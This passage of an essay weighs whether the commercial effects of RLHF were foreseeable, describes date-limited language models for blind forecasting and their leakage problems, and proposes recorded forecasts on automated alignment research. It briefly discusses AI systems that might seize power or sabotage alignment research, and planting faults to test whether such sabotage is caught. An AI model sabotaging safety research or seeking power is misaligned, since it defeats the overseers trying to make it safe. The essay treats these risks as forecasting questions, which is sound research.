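Marks can use hindsight because he is asking what to do next, and he knows in 2026 how Christiano's policy turned out, which Christiano could not have known in 2017. Suppose that sound policies turn out badly a quarter of the time and unsound ones three-quarters of the time. Someone who thinks a policy is equally likely to be sound or unsound should be 75% sure that it is unsound after one bad result. She can drop it without believing that the people who first adopted it should have known better. Equally, proving that they were not at fault is not a reason to continue it.

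Marks's rule may be a little too hasty, because sound policies sometimes have bad results and conditions change. A better test is whether the cause of the bad result is still present. If RLHF sped up the race by making models more useful to customers, the AI systems that Marks's team helps develop to grade work nobody can easily check could well do the same.

### Judges who do not know the ending

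The most direct way to find out what was foreseeable would be to ask judges who don't know what happened. Nobody seems to have done this for safety research.

The experimenters would take the 2017 paper and add 40 others drawn at random from the machine learning and alignment research of the same period. For each paper, they would compile a file of documents from before its publication, with the names removed. The judges would estimate the chance that, within five years, companies would be selling products based on the method, and the chance that at least three rival companies would adopt it. The forgotten papers matter as much as the famous one because they provide a baseline. If the judges gave RLHF 15%, it stood out at the time if they gave the typical forgotten method 2%, but not if they gave it 14%.

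Human judges are hard to find, because specialists would recognise RLHF even without names, and people who didn't recognise it might know too little to judge. An experimenter could instead tell a language model to ignore everything after 2016, but models seem to follow such instructions only partly. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving nine models more than 450 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and telling them to use only what was known before January 2023. Some questions were resolved before any model's training data ended, and the rest only after every model's had. Models that ignored later information would have done about equally well on both sets. These models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have seen, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap.

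The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen.

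Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem, because about 98% of it did not mention later events. The models that reasoned most carefully had the largest gaps. Fischhoff's students could not ignore the outcome either. The instruction worked worst on politics and world affairs, where it closed a third of the gap, perhaps because models have read so much about famous events. If so, ChatGPT would be especially hard to ignore.

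It is safer to use a model that never saw the later text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) built chat models from text available before a fixed date, mainly for finance research. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, each with a different final year, and found a clear change at that year in how well each model predicted text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reached 4 billion parameters, came close to ordinary open models of about that size on standard tests, and released a version for each year. A model whose training text ends in 2016 could therefore judge the 2017 paper, and one whose text ends in 2021 could judge InstructGPT. The summarisation paper is harder to judge this way, because a model whose text ends in 2019 would have no information about GPT-3.

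Even these models can pick up later information by accident. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on books and records from 1700 to 1913, and had to strip out modern library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. They report that another group's model, meant to have no information from after 1930, correctly named who was US president in 1936. A 2016 web page that somebody edited in 2023 would likewise introduce later information into a model meant to judge RLHF. Fine-tuning can also bring in modern ideas, because developers usually rely on a current model to write or grade the examples. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by using answers made only of words from the old documents, apart from a few grammatical words.

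Leakage doesn't always matter. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) used language models to read central-bank documents as part of an economic forecasting system. It found that the models remembered later events, but that this did not measurably improve the forecasts. Leakage is a greater risk for the questions about RLHF, since a single remembered fact would give away the answer.

A bigger problem is that the date-limited models are weak. If a model with 4 billion parameters gave RLHF a 2% chance of commercial success, that might only mean that the model is bad at reasoning about business. He and colleagues describe their models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what was predictable. If a weak model picked out RLHF from the other papers, that would therefore be good evidence that its success was foreseeable, but a miss would show very little.

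Much stronger models may not do well either. *FAME* (2026) found that leading language models could not reliably tell which new papers would have a large impact. A system that also tracked how research topics were developing did better. *ForeCite* (2025) reports a much better result, a rank correlation of 0.826 between predicted and actual citation rates, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. But it was tested on papers held out of training, which were not necessarily published after the training papers.

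Other researchers have set narrower tasks. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests predictions of which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks, including ideas from unpublished projects. A date-limited version of this test could help settle whether anyone should have expected RLHF to work. *PreScience* (2026) tests predictions of what future papers will contain. Models' scores on one of its tasks changed only modestly between the month before their training data ended and the month after, so leakage may be less of a problem for that task. None of these projects tests predictions of how an industry will react to a method, which is what the dispute over RLHF is mostly about.

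### A case that is still open

Researchers can record what they expect from automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work of making later AI systems safe, before anyone knows the outcome. Ngo says Anthropic has pushed hard in this direction over the past year. He thinks making models better at alignment research is nearly the same as making them better at capabilities research, and that the work will speed up AI much more than its supporters expect. He suggests that if such a project had existed a few years ago, it might well have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

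Marks defends a version of the plan in which each generation of AI systems has to be safe enough not to seize power, honest enough not to sabotage the research, and capable enough to help people make the next generation safe. He argues that if this has any chance of working, small improvements in each generation are worth a great deal. Ngo objects that nobody has a reliable way to tell how close a system is to taking over, so a company could believe the plan was working until it failed.

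Under the standard proposed here, the existence and kind of the effect on capabilities are already foreseeable. Ngo has published his warning, and Marks accepts that progress on alignment will almost inevitably speed up commercial AI, so nobody who starts this work now can later claim that the possibility was never raised. Forecasts would be most useful for the size and timing of the effect, which are still unknown.

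Researchers can also look up some evidence first. A commenter on Ngo's history who worked on the paper *Safetywashing* reported that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested, including ones for learning human preferences, correlated closely with models' general capabilities. Researchers could check tests of alignment research in the same way, by seeing whether the models that score well are simply the ones that are best at AI research in general.

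Supporters and critics should then each write down probabilities or figures for questions like these:

1. When a company builds a tool for automated alignment research, will its capabilities teams be using it within a year?
2. By the end of 2027, how much faster will AI assistance have made alignment research, and how much faster will it have made capabilities research?
3. By the end of 2028, will an AI system working on alignment have come up with a training method that at least two rival companies use to make their models more capable?
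4. What share of the alignment results that AI systems produce will outside reviewers still accept a year later?
5. By the end of 2027, will a company have found one of its AI systems sabotaging alignment research?
6. If the forecaster's own team stopped this work, who would do it instead, and how much later?

Asking whether a company has found sabotage isn't enough, because a company that finds none may have either a trustworthy system or poor detection. The company could plant faults in some of the research and record how many its staff catch. To compare research speeds, both sides would have to agree on a measure beforehand. Otherwise they will end up disagreeing about which work counts as real alignment, as Christiano and Alfour expected to. They also need to agree on what automated alignment research covers, since one commenter took Anthropic's stated plan to be about fairly simple tasks,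 whereas Marks describes something much more ambitious.

Ngo's prediction of "more than its supporters expect" can't be scored until the supporters give a figure. Suppose he gives the question about capabilities teams 70% and a supporter gives it 20%. If the tool does spread, his Brier score is 0.09 and the supporter's is 0.64. One question could go either way by luck, so it would take a few dozen to show whose judgement deserves more weight.

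Each forecaster should also say what result would make them change course. Ngo recommends that people state the beliefs their decisions depend on, and admit publicly when events disprove those beliefs or they change their minds. He wants individuals to do this because a group statement lets each member avoid responsibility for it. He thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, its employees and the wider field would have found it much easier to respond when Anthropic began to do so. For automated alignment research, a supporter might write that she will stop if, by the end of 2027, AI assistance has sped up capabilities research twice as much as alignment research, and a critic might write that he will withdraw his objection if it has not.
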